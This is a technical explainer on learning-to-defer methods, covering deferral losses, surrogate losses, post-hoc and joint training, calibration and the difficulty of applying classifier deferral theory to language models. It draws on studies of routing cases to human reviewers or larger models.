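# Learning to defer with language models: deciding when a model should hand off to a person

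## How learning to defer works for a classifier

Learning to defer is a family of machine-learning methods that let an automated system either answer each case or pass it on. The recipient is often a person, such as a doctor or a content moderator, and sometimes a larger, more expensive model. Online platforms already divide work this way. *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues, 2026) describes content moderation in which a model catches posts that plainly break the rules and people judge the ambiguous ones.

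Researchers developed these methods for classifiers, which are programs that choose one label from a fixed list, such as "pneumonia" or "no pneumonia". The theory fits language models less well because they write free text, but the methods proposed for them still use the same terms and much of the same math.

### The deferral loss

The predictor, $h$, is a classifier that takes an input $x$, such as a chest X-ray, and returns one of $K$ labels. A deferral rule $r$, which many papers call the rejector, takes the same input and returns 0 (let the predictor answer) or 1 (defer). The reviewer, called the "expert" in most papers, gives an answer $m$ on the deferred cases. The true label is $y$.

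Training such a system requires a single number for how badly the whole arrangement does, reviewer included. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, write it like this:

$$L(h,r)=\mathbb{E}\big[\,\ell(x,y,h(x))\cdot\mathbf{1}\{r(x)=0\}\;+\;\ell_{\text{exp}}(x,y,m)\cdot\mathbf{1}\{r(x)=1\}\,\big]$$

Here $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over cases, and $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ equals 1 when the condition in the braces holds and 0 otherwise. Each case adds either the predictor's loss, if the predictor answers, or the reviewer's cost, if the system defers. This is the deferral loss. In its simplest version, a mistake counts as 1, whoever makes it, and a review adds nothing, so $L$ is the error rate of the combined system. But reviews are rarely free. In *Principled Approaches for Learning to Defer with Multiple Experts*, Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2023) suggest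 a reviewer's cost of $\alpha\cdot\mathbf{1}\{m\neq y\}+\beta$, where $\alpha$ weights the reviewer's mistakes and $\beta$ is a fixed charge for each review.

This loss does not depend on whether the predictor would have been right about a case it hands over. The predictor can therefore be very inaccurate on half of all inputs without increasing the loss, provided the reviewer takes that half and handles it well.

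### From refusing to deferring

The idea predates the term "learning to defer". In 1970 the engineer C. K. Chow worked out when a pattern-recognition program should refuse to answer. Suppose the penalty is 1 for an error and a fixed amount $c$ for a refusal. Chow's rule, as given in *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023), is to refuse whenever the probability of the most likely label is at most $1-c$. If the penalty for a refusal is a fifth of the penalty for an error, the program refuses whenever the most likely label has a probability of 0.8 or less.

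Chow's rule needs no information about what happens to a refused case. In *Predict Responsibly*, Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) objected that someone still has to decide the case, and that this person is better at some cases than others. Their example is a model that detects melanoma but is unreliable on the non-pigmented kind. Chow's rule would pass those cases to a doctor. If the doctor is even worse at them, the model should answer even when its confidence is low. Madras and colleagues therefore replaced the constant $c$ with the reviewer's loss on the case, and named the result learning to defer. They also proved that the older method is a special case of theirs, in which the reviewer's loss is the same on every example, as it would be for a reviewer who never errs.

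Madras and colleagues tested the idea on COMPAS, a dataset of criminal defendants, where the task is to predict who will reoffend. Because real decision data were hard to obtain, they used a small neural network in place of a human judge, and simulated reviewers like this are common in the field. They gave this decision-maker one fact that the model lacked (whether the defendant had reoffended violently), then flipped its predictions with 30% probability for defendants below the mean age, which made it less accurate overall than the model. The learned rule deferred more often on older defendants, where the decision-maker was reliable, than on younger ones. It beat the reject option at every deferral rate, and the best combination of model and decision-maker beat either one alone.

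### "Defer" as one more label

The deferral loss is hard to minimise directly. It consists of yes-or-no steps, so a small change to the model's parameters usually leaves it unchanged, and gradient descent has no slope to follow. The usual remedy is to replace it during training with a smooth function called a surrogate loss.

Mozannar and Sontag found a neat one. An ordinary classifier computes a score for each of the $K$ labels. They add one more score, for "defer", and treat it as label $K+1$. A function called the softmax turns all $K+1$ scores into positive numbers $p$ that add up to 1. The loss on one training example is then

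$$-\log p_{y}\;-\;\mathbf{1}\{m=y\}\,\log p_{\text{defer}}$$

The first term is the standard classification loss, which raises the score of the true label. The second term applies only to examples that the reviewer got right, and it raises the score of "defer". Once trained, the system picks the highest-scoring of the $K+1$ options. The method needs one extra output on an existing network and a record of whether the reviewer was right on each training example.

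For a given input, let $\eta_i$ be the true probability of label $i$ and $q$ the probability that the reviewer is right. Mozannar and Sontag show that the loss is lowest when each label gets $\eta_i/(1+q)$ and "defer" gets $q/(1+q)$. These values have the same divisor, so a system that minimizes the loss defers when the reviewer is more likely to be right than the most probable label. If that label has probability 0.7 and the reviewer is right 90% of the time, the two values are 0.37 and 0.47, and the system defers.

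Theorists call this property consistency, or more exactly Bayes-consistency. Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2025) define it to mean that driving the surrogate loss towards its lowest possible value also drives the deferral loss towards its own. This guarantee is limited in practice because it assumes a search over all possible functions, and no real network can represent them all. Realizable $\mathcal{H}$-consistency applies instead to the family of functions being trained. If some member of that family, together with the reviewer, makes no errors, then minimising the surrogate loss leads to zero error. The original extra-class loss lacks this second guarantee, but newer losses have both.

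Consistency also doesn't determine how a loss behaves during training. Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer*, studied systems with several reviewers, where the extra-class loss gains a term for every reviewer who is right. If six of eight reviewers are right about an example, it gets seven times the weight it would have in ordinary training. Such examples tend to be easy, so training focuses less on the borderline cases, where the choice to defer matters most. Their alternative uses one softmax for the labels and a separate score between 0 and 1 for each reviewer. In their comparison, it was the only method that stayed stable as the number of reviewers grew.

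### Joint training and post-hoc rules

The extra-class method is a form of joint training, in which the classifier and the deferral rule are trained together. This can help when the classifier has too little capacity to fit all the data. Mozannar and Sontag give an example with two groups of data, a classifier that can only draw straight boundaries, and a reviewer who is perfect on the larger group. If the classifier is trained alone, it learns a compromise line that fits neither group well. Joint training lets it ignore the reviewer's group and fit the smaller one properly.

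The case for joint training seems stronger when data are scarce. Mozannar and Sontag trained on 2,000 images from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten classes, with a simulated reviewer who knew five of the classes perfectly and guessed on the rest. Joint training reached 70.12% accuracy for the whole system. Training one model to classify and another to predict whether the reviewer would be right, then comparing their confidence, reached 62.33%.

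The test that comes closest to real people is less clear-cut than it looks. Mozannar and Sontag simulated an average human annotator by sampling from labels that crowdworkers had given to CIFAR-10 images, which produced a reviewer with 95.22% accuracy. The jointly trained system scored 96.29% and the confidence comparison 95.09%. But the joint system sent about 48% of the images to the reviewer, and its rival sent about 21%. If reviews are free, joint training wins. If a review costs more than roughly 4% of what an error costs, the ranking flips, at least for these two systems as trained. (Neither was trained with a charge for reviews, so both might do better after retuning.)

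Charging for reviews also causes trouble in training. Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues (2022), in *Post-hoc Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, added a fixed cost $c_0$ per review and found that the joint losses then underfit, with the classifier getting worse even on its training data. Their explanation is that the fixed cost makes the loss treat every wrong label as slightly right. On an input that the reviewer gets wrong, the target for label $i$ becomes $(\eta_i+c_0)/(1+Kc_0)$. With 100 labels and a review cost of 0.1, a label that is certainly correct has a target of 0.10 instead of 1, and every other label has about 0.009. A network trained on finite data can easily confuse the correct label with the others.

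They train the predictor first, then fit a deferral rule post hoc. The first version of this method estimates the label probabilities and the reviewer's error rate once, then defers whenever the predictor's chance of error is at least the reviewer's chance of error plus $c_0$, the price of a review. If that price changes, only $c_0$ has to be updated, with no retraining. The second version freezes the predictor and trains only the "defer" score. In tests on image datasets, where a larger network trained on a subset of the classes served as the reviewer, both versions beat the joint losses at most deferral rates, especially when the system deferred few cases. Chow's rule did badly when the system deferred many cases, because it kept sending images to a reviewer that was close to guessing.

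Post-hoc rules also have a weakness, because any flaw in the predictor carries over into the final system. For language models, however, they are usually the only option, because few organisations that deploy a large model can retrain it around their own reviewers. The method in *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026), for instance, keeps the language model's responses fixed and learns only when to defer.

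### The expected-cost threshold

Whether training is post-hoc or joint, the best decision is to answer or defer, whichever has the lower expected loss. Suppose a wrong answer has a loss of 10 and a review has a loss of 1, in the same unit. If $p$ is the probability that the predictor's answer is right, answering has an expected loss of $10(1-p)$. If the reviewer is infallible, deferring has a loss of 1. The system should therefore follow Chow's rule and defer when $10(1-p)>1$, which means when $p$ is below 0.90.

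If the reviewer is right only 95% of the time, a review still costs 1, but one review in twenty also ends in a mistake that costs 10. The expected cost of a review is then $1+0.05\times10=1.5$, and the threshold falls to 0.85. The model now keeps a case with $p=0.87$, which it would have handed to an infallible reviewer.

In general, if a wrong answer costs $C$, a review costs $R$, and the reviewer is right with probability $q$, the system should defer when

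$$C(1-p)>R+C(1-q),\qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad p<q-\frac{R}{C}$$

At the threshold, both choices have the same expected loss. The formula holds when a reviewer's mistake does as much harm as the model's. If the harms differ, the second $C$ takes a different value.

The quantity $q$ is the reviewer's accuracy on *this* case, or at least this kind of case, and an overall average can mislead badly. Suppose the melanoma doctor is right 60% of the time on non-pigmented lesions. The threshold for those lesions is then 0.50, so a model with a 55% chance of being right should answer, though Chow's rule would have it refuse. In *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?*, Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues (2023) studied cascades, in which one model answers first and passes some cases to a second model that uses more compute. They proved that the first model's confidence alone is enough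 to decide when to defer if ranking cases by $p$ gives the same order as ranking them by $p-q$. This condition holds when the recipient is equally good at everything. It generally fails when the recipient is a specialist, or when some cases have unreliable labels, so that the first model is unsure and the second can do no better than chance.

Estimating $q$ has a limit that better training can't remove. A reviewer can outdo the best possible predictor only by using information that the predictor lacks, such as years of acquaintance with a patient, and the deferral rule lacks that information too. Nalisnick and colleagues show that the rule must be accurate enough to identify the cases where each party is better, and that this is impossible when the reviewer relies on things the system cannot observe. The formula also treats $q$ as stable. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*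 (2026) rejects this assumption because people tire, and *Too Much of the Same* (2026) rejects it because the deferral rule changes what reviewers see.

### Calibration, AUROC and the deferral curve

How well the threshold works depends on how accurate $p$ is. A model is calibrated when its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so about 160 of 200 answers given with 80% confidence should be correct. If answers marked 0.90 are right only 75% of the time, they still clear the 0.85 threshold in the example above, but each costs 2.5 on average when a review would have cost 1.5.

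Calibration alone isn't enough for deciding which cases to defer. A model that is right on 70% of cases and assigns a confidence of 0.70 to every one is calibrated in a weak sense, but its confidence scores can't be used to choose between cases. For this reason, Nalisnick and colleagues treat calibration as a matter of degree, ranging from confidence that is right on average over all inputs to confidence that is right for each input separately.

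AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well an uncertainty score separates wrong answers from right ones. It is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen right one. Suppose two wrong answers have scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and three right answers have 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1. The wrong answer scores higher in five of the six possible pairs of a wrong answer and a right one, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A score that carries no information has an AUROC of 0.5. Only the order of the scores matters, so halving them all would leave the AUROC unchanged, and a model can have an excellent AUROC but terrible calibration.

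A deferral curve plots the quality of the whole system, model and reviewer together, against its deferral rate, the share of cases that it defers. Suppose the model gets 80 of 100 cases right and the reviewer is always right. Deferring 20 cases at random catches 4 of the errors on average and raises accuracy to 84%. Deferring exactly the 20 errors raises it to 100%, and a signal that places 12 errors among the 20 deferred cases raises it to 92%. *I Know What I Don't Know* (Rabanser, Rauschmayr and colleagues, 2025) judges a deferral method by how closely its curve approaches the ideal one. If the reviewer makes mistakes, the curve can rise and then fall, and it must do so when a mixture of model and reviewer beats either alone. Comparing two systems at a single point on each curve, as in the crowdworker test, can therefore mislead.

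### Where a language model's probabilities come from

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the text so far. The software picks one, appends it to the text, and runs the model again. After "The capital of Australia is", the token "Canberra" might get a probability of 0.92 and "Sydney" 0.05.

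Each step is a classification with a very long list of labels, and Rabanser and colleagues apply the methods above to it quite directly. They measure how spread out the probabilities are at each position, average over the whole answer, and pass the case to a larger model when the average is too high. But the token probabilities describe how likely the model is to write particular words, while the $p$ in the threshold formula is the chance that the answer is right.

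## Why the classifier method does not carry over to free text

The gap between likely words and right answers is only one difficulty. The classifier method assumes that answers come from a fixed list, that the training data include a reviewer's answer to every case, that "defer" can be added to the list, that the developer can retrain the model, and that future cases will resemble past ones. Free text makes all five assumptions harder to meet, some much more than others.

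### Many right answers, and errors of different sizes

In the simplest deferral loss, an answer is wrong if it differs from the true label. Text allows no such test. If the reference answer is "Stop taking ibuprofen", then "Discontinue the ibuprofen" is just as good, but a program that compares the two strings will count it as an error. The model's probability also spreads over all the acceptable wordings. Suppose there are 50 of them and each has a probability of 0.02. The likeliest output then has a probability of only 0.02, and Chow's rule would refuse to answer, even though the chance of a right answer is close to 1. (Long answers look less probable still, for reasons that have little to do with truth.)

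Answers can also be partly right. In *Optimal Query Allocation in Extractive QA with LLMs* (Montreuil, Yeo and colleagues, 2026), Llama-3-8B, a mid-sized open model, matched the reference answer exactly on 67.8% of questions from the reading test SQuAD, but scored 80.2 on a measure that gives partial credit for shared words.

The threshold formula from the previous section puts one price, $C$, on every mistake. For text, the system has to compare expected harms directly, and defer when

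$$\mathbb{E}[\ell(x,a)]>R+\mathbb{E}[\ell(x,b)]$$

where $a$ is the model's answer, $b$ is the reviewer's answer, $\ell$ measures how much harm an answer does, and $R$ is still the cost of a review. Take two drafts that each have a 10% chance of containing an error. In one, the likely error is a misspelled street name, which costs 1. In the other it is a tenfold overdose, which costs 1,000. If a review costs 5 and the reviewer never errs, the system should send the first draft (expected harm 0.1) and hand off the second (expected harm 100), although $p$ is 0.9 for both. Somebody has to supply $\ell$, which means deciding how bad each kind of mistake would be.

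### A reviewer's answer for every training case

In *A Unifying Post-Processing Framework for Multi-Objective Learn-to-Defer Problems*, Charusaie and Samadi (2024) set out the usual requirement that each training example consist of an input, its true label and the reviewer's decision. They treat that decision as random because the same person may judge the same case differently on another day.

Records of human decisions are scarce even for yes-or-no questions. The COMPAS data cover 7,214 defendants, but human assessments exist for only 1,000 of them. For these, people read a short description of each defendant and predicted whether the defendant would reoffend within two years. Charusaie and Samadi had no human decisions for a second dataset, on incomes, so they simulated a reviewer who was right 85% of the time about white people and 60% of the time about everyone else. For free text, each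 record would be a written answer that someone would also have to mark.

People who take over from a language model also often edit its draft instead of answering from scratch. This breaks Charusaie and Samadi's formal condition that the model's own answer must have no effect on the outcome once the system defers a case. A good draft saves the reviewer time, and a fluent but wrong one might mislead them, so the reviewer's accuracy $q$ and the cost $R$ both depend on the draft. If correcting a nearly right draft takes two minutes and fixing a bad one takes fifteen, there is no single $R$ to put into the formula. Edits made to one model's drafts are also a poor guide to how the same reviewer would do with another model's. It is unclear how much this matters in practice, because in the experiments described below the recipient always answers from scratch.

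### Why "defer" labels are not enough

A team could make a record with less work by marking each of its old cases "should have been handed off" or "fine as it was", and then train a classifier on the marks. Charusaie and Samadi proved that this can fail no matter how many cases the team collects.

The counterexample uses two settings. In both, the input doesn't help predict whether the model or the reviewer will be right, so the best rule treats every case alike. The team marks a case "defer" if the reviewer was right and the model was wrong, and "don't defer" otherwise.

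| | Mark | Setting A | Setting B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | don't defer | 2/3 | 0 |
| Only the reviewer right | defer | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Only the model right | don't defer | 0 | 2/3 |
| Error rate if the system always defers | | 0 | 2/3 |
| Error rate if the system never defers | | 1/3 | 1/3 |

In both settings a third of the cases carry the mark "defer", scattered at random. A learning procedure that sees only the inputs and the marks can't tell the settings apart. Yet the system should always defer in A and never defer in B, where always deferring would double the error rate. (The paper puts the cost of using the wrong rule at 2/3 in both settings. In A it is actually 1/3, which doesn't affect the argument.)

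The mark reduces two facts, whether the model was right and whether the reviewer was right, to one. "Don't defer" covers both cases where a review would have been harmless and cases where it would have introduced an error. Changing the marking rule doesn't help. Either mark is defensible when the model and the reviewer are both right, and also when they are both wrong, so there are four possible rules. Charusaie and Samadi construct a counterexample for each. Settings A and B also show that marking "defer" whenever the model was wrong, probably the rule most people would think of first, doesn't work.

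The difficulty lies in predicting new cases. For cases already in the training set, Charusaie and Samadi show that simply ranking them by the difference between the model's loss and the person's gives a nearly optimal choice of which to defer, even with a cap on the number of reviews.

The remedy is to record both facts, estimate $p$ and $q$ separately, and compare them. Mozannar and Sontag's loss avoids the problem because it takes the true label and the reviewer's correctness as separate inputs. For a language model, this means marking both the model's and the reviewer's answers to the same question, which roughly doubles the marking.

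### No short list for "defer" to join

The extra-class method puts "defer" in the same softmax as the $K$ labels. If the labels were whole answers, the softmax would need an entry for every possible text. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{470}$ texts of 100 tokens.

Even if someone could build such a list, the comparison would give the wrong result. The method defers when the reviewer's chance of being right exceeds the probability of the most likely label. In the ibuprofen example that probability is 0.02, so the system would hand the case to anyone who is right more than 2% of the time. Montreuil and colleagues' method for several reviewers gives each one a separate score, but this wouldn't fix the problem because the method still compares that score with the probability of the most likely label. Other losses for several reviewers, such as those in *Theory and Algorithms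 for Learning with Multi-Class Abstention and Multi-Expert Deferral* (2025), keep the enlarged list of labels.

Another option is to add "defer" to the model's vocabulary, so that it competes with the next token at every step. The list of choices is then finite, but the training data would have to show whether the reviewer would have chosen the right next token, given everything the model had written so far. Reviewers don't normally work one token at a time. A review cost would also cause more trouble than it does with images. In the formula of Narasimhan and colleagues, with a review cost of 0.1 and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the training target for a token that is certainly correct falls to about 0.0002. *Learning to Partially Defer for Sequences* (2025) instead uses a separate deferral decision for each token, which suits systems that hand over part of an answer.

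### Models that developers can't retrain, and users who can ask anything

Many language models are available only through an interface that takes and returns text, which rules out joint training. Some interfaces also hide the token probabilities. This limited access is probably the least serious of the five problems, because post-hoc rules leave the model unchanged, though they will need refitting whenever the provider replaces the model.

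The assumption about future cases is harder to work around. Consistency guarantees describe the average loss over a fixed population of inputs. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) points out that the classical theory also assumes a fixed dataset and a fixed set of reviewers. Its alternative updates the rule as cases arrive and allows the available reviewers to change, but it still chooses among labels.

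Charusaie and Samadi's method offers some protection against unusual inputs, because it can cap the share of them that the model answers itself. To apply the cap, though, the developer needs to know how much more common each input is among unusual cases than among ordinary ones. For a chest X-ray classifier, images from another hospital's scanner might serve as examples of unusual cases. But for a customer-service assistant trained on questions about refunds, the unusual cases include customs law, poetry and anything else a person might type.

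### Turning the answer into a label

The most direct way around these obstacles is to ask the language model for a label. *L2D-Clinical* (Kondadadi and Ortega, 2026) does this with medical text. Its first model is a version of BERT, a small language model, fine-tuned as a classifier. This classifier can defer to GPT-5-nano, a general-purpose OpenAI model prompted to reply with only the name or number of a category.

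One task is to decide whether a sentence from a medical case report describes an adverse drug event. The other is to classify a treatment's outcome as effective, adverse or neutral from hospital discharge notes. The deferral rule is a logistic regression on 18 features, including the spread of BERT's probabilities, the length of the text, and whether it contains phrases such as "caused by". The scores below are F1, which combines missed cases and false alarms into one number with a maximum of 1.

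| | Adverse drug events | Treatment outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| BERT alone | 0.911 | 0.887 |
| GPT-5-nano alone | 0.765 | 0.967 |
| Learned deferral | 0.928 | 0.980 |
| Share of cases deferred | 7% | 16.8% |

The drug-event result is more interesting because deferring to a model that was worse overall still helped. BERT found 88% of the adverse events. GPT-5-nano found 95%, though with many more false alarms, so it could catch some of the sentences that BERT missed. Deferring a random 7% of sentences lowered the score to 0.903. Kondadadi and Ortega are wrong to present this as a departure from earlier research, which they say assumed that the human expert was always better. The deferral loss makes no such assumption, and the simulated judge of Madras and colleagues was also less accurate overall than the model.

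The gain in each task amounts to only about five test cases. In the drug-event task, accuracy on 500 sentences rose from 94.8% to 95.8%. In the other task, the combined system made 4 errors on 279 test cases, while GPT-5-nano alone made about 9.

The training target also has a weakness. Kondadadi and Ortega train the deferral rule to predict whether BERT is wrong, which is the marking rule that fails in settings A and B. They then choose the threshold that gives the whole system the best F1 on held-out data. This partly compensates for the weakness, because the threshold reflects how good GPT-5-nano is on average. But the rule cannot directly separate the sentences that GPT-5-nano would get right from those that both models would get wrong.

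Restricting a language model to labels restores the classifier theory in full, but a model that can only output "effective" can't explain its reasoning or add that the dose was unusually low. Using labels can also hide ambiguity in the data. For the treatment outcomes, Kondadadi and Ortega had two other language models label 3,321 cases and kept the 2,782 on which the models agreed. A medical expert checked 139 of those and agreed with every label. But the filter removed about a sixth of the cases, probably including many of the ambiguous ones that a hand-off rule most needs to catch.

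### Choosing a span of text

Extractive question answering is an intermediate case between labels and free text. The system receives a question and a passage, and must answer with a continuous stretch of the passage. Choosing where the answer starts and choosing where it ends are therefore both classifications over positions in the passage.

Montreuil and colleagues built a deferral method for this task. The default model, Llama-3.2-1B, is small enough to run on a phone and can defer to two specialised question-answering models, ALBERT-Base and ALBERT-XXL. All three models stay fixed, and the method trains only a tiny router. The penalty for a wrong start or end position by the default model is 1. The penalty for a specialist combines its errors with a charge for consulting it, as in the formula of Mao, Mohri and Zhong.

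On each training question, the loss pushes the router towards every model with a weight equal to the sum of the other models' costs. Suppose the default model gets a position wrong, at a cost of 1, and both specialists get it right, with fees of 0.1 and 0.3. The weights are then 0.4 for the default model, 1.3 for the cheaper specialist and 1.1 for the more expensive one, so the router is pushed most strongly towards the cheaper specialist. When a new question arrives, the router adds each model's scores for the start and end positions and sends the question to the model with the highest total. Montreuil and colleagues prove that the loss is consistent, assuming the start and end positions are independent given the question and passage.

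They tested the method on SQuADv1, on SQuADv2 (which adds questions the passage doesn't answer) and on the trivia dataset TriviaQA. On their own, the models performed as follows, with compute measured in billions of arithmetic operations per passage.

| Model | SQuADv1 exact match | SQuADv2 exact match | TriviaQA exact match | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B (default) | 49.9% | 35.0% | 41.3% | 374 |
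| ALBERT-Base | 84.2% | 77.1% | 86.6% | 33 |
| ALBERT-XXL | 89.4% | 84.1% | 91.6% | 928 |
| Llama-3-8B | 67.8% | 59.5% | 48.5% | 2,680 |

The router had a lower deferral loss than random allocation at every fee tested. As fees rose, it moved questions to the cheaper models and accuracy declined gradually. It was at least four times as efficient as running Llama-3-8B on every question.

These comparisons are not very demanding, because sending every question to ALBERT-Base would be far more accurate than using the default model, Llama-3-8B, and would take less than a tenth of the compute. Montreuil and colleagues keep Llama as the default because a phone also needs a model for general requests. That is reasonable, but it almost guarantees that deferral will look good. In a separate test, ALBERT-Base was the default and ALBERT-XXL the only specialist. With no penalty for consulting the specialist,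 the new router and three older ones all scored 84.2%, the same as ALBERT-Base alone, although sending every question to ALBERT-XXL would have scored about 89%. When consultation was penalized, the new router had the best ratio of accuracy to cost, but a router can raise that ratio by consulting less.

The span method keeps the mathematics of classification and allows far more answers than a short list of labels. But the answer has to appear word for word in the passage, which rules out summaries, advice and computer code.

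### Scoring whole answers

A quality measure works on any text and scores the complete answer instead of marking it right or wrong. In *GATEKEEPER*, Rabanser, Rauschmayr and colleagues (2025) used one to test deferral on image captions. They gave Gemini, Google's large language model, the generated caption and a reference caption, asked whether the two meant the same thing, and computed a score from the probabilities of "Yes" and "No".

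Gatekeeper itself is a way to fine-tune a small model so that its confidence becomes a better guide to when it should defer to a larger one. Its loss has two parts:

$$\mathcal{L}=\alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{right}}+(1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{wrong}}$$

$\mathcal{L}_{\text{right}}$ pushes up the probability of the small model's prediction when it is right, and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{wrong}}$ pushes the model towards giving every option the same probability when the prediction is wrong. The weight $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, balances the two terms. For text, the model then defers as in the previous section, when the average uncertainty of the tokens passes a threshold.

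The loss also applies to each token separately, so multiple correct wordings are again a problem. If the reference caption begins "A boy" and the model predicts "A child", the loss treats "child" as a mistake and trains the model to be unsure there. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge this. They used Gemini's score only to evaluate the captions, and training still compared individual tokens.

The experiments tested Gemma models with 2 and 7 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions and school mathematics, and PaliGemma models on images. Deferral was measured by how much of the possible gain over random deferral the system achieved. Low values of $\alpha$ improved this measure greatly, by up to ten times on the ARC science questions, but made the small model less accurate when it worked alone. On captions, the training strengthened the correlation between the model's confidence and Gemini's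 score.

A score for a whole answer has no clear meaning. A score of 0.5 might come from a caption that is half right or from one that Gemini couldn't classify, and the two captions could do very different amounts of harm. To use the score in a deferral rule, someone has to convert it into the same unit as the cost of a review. Any scoring mistakes also carry over into the rule.

### Larger models in place of people

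In all three of these studies, the recipient is another model, which is common in work on deferral for language models. In *ReDAct* (2026), a small model carries out tasks step by step and passes uncertain steps to a larger one. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025), a theoretical paper, suggests specialised language models as the experts that receive uncertain cases. *Cascaded Language Models for Cost-effective Human-AI Decision-Making* (2025) includes a person, but only after a small model and then a large one have both been too uncertain to answer.

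Montreuil and colleagues say that their experts could be human annotators, but this would be hard in practice because their training procedure needs every expert's answer to every training question. SQuAD has more than 100,000 questions, so at a minute each, one person would need about 1,700 hours to answer them all.

Some of the findings should also hold for human recipients. Who receives a case doesn't affect whether a signal predicts the first model's errors. Kondadadi and Ortega found that the spread of BERT's probabilities was the strongest predictor in both of their tasks, and it would still be if the cases went to a doctor. They also found that a weaker recipient can help, which should hold for people too if they make mistakes on different cases than the first model does.

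Gatekeeper's results are harder to transfer because Rabanser and colleagues assume that the large model is strictly more capable, so the small model will usually also make any error that the large one makes. Under that assumption, the system needs little more than the small model's confidence to decide when to defer. The assumption looks doubtful when the system defers to a person, since a tired reviewer can miss a detail on page 30 that a small model would have caught. Deferral to people therefore needs an estimate of $q$ for each kind of case, which Gatekeeper doesn't provide.

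Costs don't transfer, because a deferral rate that is affordable when a model receives the deferred cases could be unaffordable when people do. Kondadadi and Ortega assume that a call to GPT-5-nano costs 50 times as much as running BERT, and they imagine a hospital that processes 10,000 notes a day. At a deferral rate of 7%, GPT-5-nano would receive 700 notes. At their figure of 850 milliseconds per note, it would finish in about ten minutes, even processing them one at a time. A person who needs three minutes per note would take 35 hours, so the hospital would need four or five full-time reviewers.

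A system that defers to a person also has to be designed around longer delays. The average wait per drug-event sentence in *L2D-Clinical* is 71 milliseconds, too short for a user to notice, but a person may have other requests queued or be off work. *ReDAct* sets its threshold so that the small model calls the large one about five times per task. Those calls might add a few seconds, but sending them to a colleague instead could stretch a short task over a whole day.

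Models are also more consistent than people. A fixed model with fixed settings gives much the same answer every time, and researchers can measure its accuracy precisely by querying it on thousands of cases. A person's accuracy has to be estimated from far fewer. If a reviewer got 45 of 50 cases right, the estimate of $q$ is 0.90 with a standard error of about 0.04, so the deferral threshold is uncertain too. With 5,000 cases, the standard error would be about 0.004.

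These experiments leave out accountability. An organisation may hand a case to a person because the law requires it, because only an employee has the authority to approve a payment, or because someone must be able to justify the decision to a patient. A larger model meets none of these needs, however accurate it is, and a loss that counts only errors and fees does not measure whether they are met.

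## Choosing how much to hand over, and when

A classifier gives its whole answer at once, so a deferral rule makes one decision per case. A language model writes its answer piece by piece, and an agent (a language model that carries out a task by calling tools) may take hundreds of steps. The system can therefore defer at many points, and it can hand over all or part of a case.

| When the rule acts | Information available | Main cost | Could a person do the rest? |
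|---|---|---|---|
| Before any text | The request | More wrong guesses about which cases to defer | Yes, by answering from scratch |
| After the full answer | The request, the answer and its token probabilities | A full answer from the model, even if nobody uses it | Yes, by correcting or replacing the draft |
| Partway through | The request and the text so far | Constant monitoring, and a fragment to read | Yes, after checking the opening |
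| At a single token | The request and the text so far | A call to the recipient for each deferred token | Not in practice |
| At a single claim | The claim and a confidence score | Splitting the answer and scoring each claim | Yes, by checking the claim |
| Before an agent's step | The run so far and the proposed action | A stalled run while the agent waits | Yes, if they understand the run |

### Before the first word or after the last

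Routing a request before the model writes anything takes the least computation, because the model generates nothing for the requests that go to a person. But the routing rule has to predict from the request alone whether the model would succeed. For example, two requests to summarise a contract can look alike, but the model might get only one of them wrong because of an odd clause on page 12. A rule applied after the model has answered can also use the answer's token probabilities or, if the answer is code, the result of running it.

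Shaikh (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, objects that judging finished answers means paying for every answer in full, including those that went wrong in the first line. This cost matters if the recipient is a slightly larger model, but hardly matters if it is a person. If a draft costs one cent and a review costs five dollars, throwing the draft away adds 0.2% to the cost of the review. For single answers that go to people, waiting for the full text is therefore usually better because it provides more information for the decision. Early routing still makes sense for requests that have to go to a person anyway, and it prevents a wrong draft from influencing the reviewer.

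### Passing on tokens, or the rest of the text

In *Learning to Partially Defer for Sequences*, Rayan and Tewari propose two rules for handing over part of a text. Both are post-hoc rules. The token-level rule decides at every position whether the model or the expert supplies the next token. For a text of $N$ tokens, its loss is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\Big[\ell(y,\hat y_j)\cdot\mathbf{1}\{r_j=0\}+c_j\cdot\mathbf{1}\{r_j=1\}\Big]$$

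Here $\hat y_j$ is the model's token at position $j$, $c_j$ is the cost of using the expert there, and $r_j$ is the deferral decision, which depends on the request and on everything written so far. This is the ordinary deferral loss, averaged over the positions. Earlier decisions affect later positions, though, because the model continues from whatever the expert wrote. One good word from the expert near the start can prevent later mistakes and make further calls unnecessary.

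Some experts can't supply one token at a time. For them, the one-time rule picks a single position from which the expert writes everything that remains:

$$\sum_{j\in J}\Big[\ell(y,\hat y_{<j})+\tilde c_j\Big]\cdot\mathbf{1}\{r=j\}$$

$J$ is the set of allowed positions, $\hat y_{<j}$ is the model's text before position $j$, and $\tilde c_j$ is the cost of having the expert finish, including any mistakes the expert makes. Choosing $r=1$ hands over the whole text, and $r=N+1$ hands over nothing.

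Suppose a model starts a four-paragraph letter and can hand the rest to a colleague who makes no mistakes and charges 2 per paragraph. The expected harm from the model's errors is 0 if it writes only the first paragraph, 1 if it writes two, 7 if it writes three and 9 if it writes all four. Fees and expected harm add up to 8 if the colleague writes everything, 6 if they take over after the first paragraph, 5 if they take over after the second, and 9 if they take over after the third or not at all. It is therefore best to hand over after the second paragraph.

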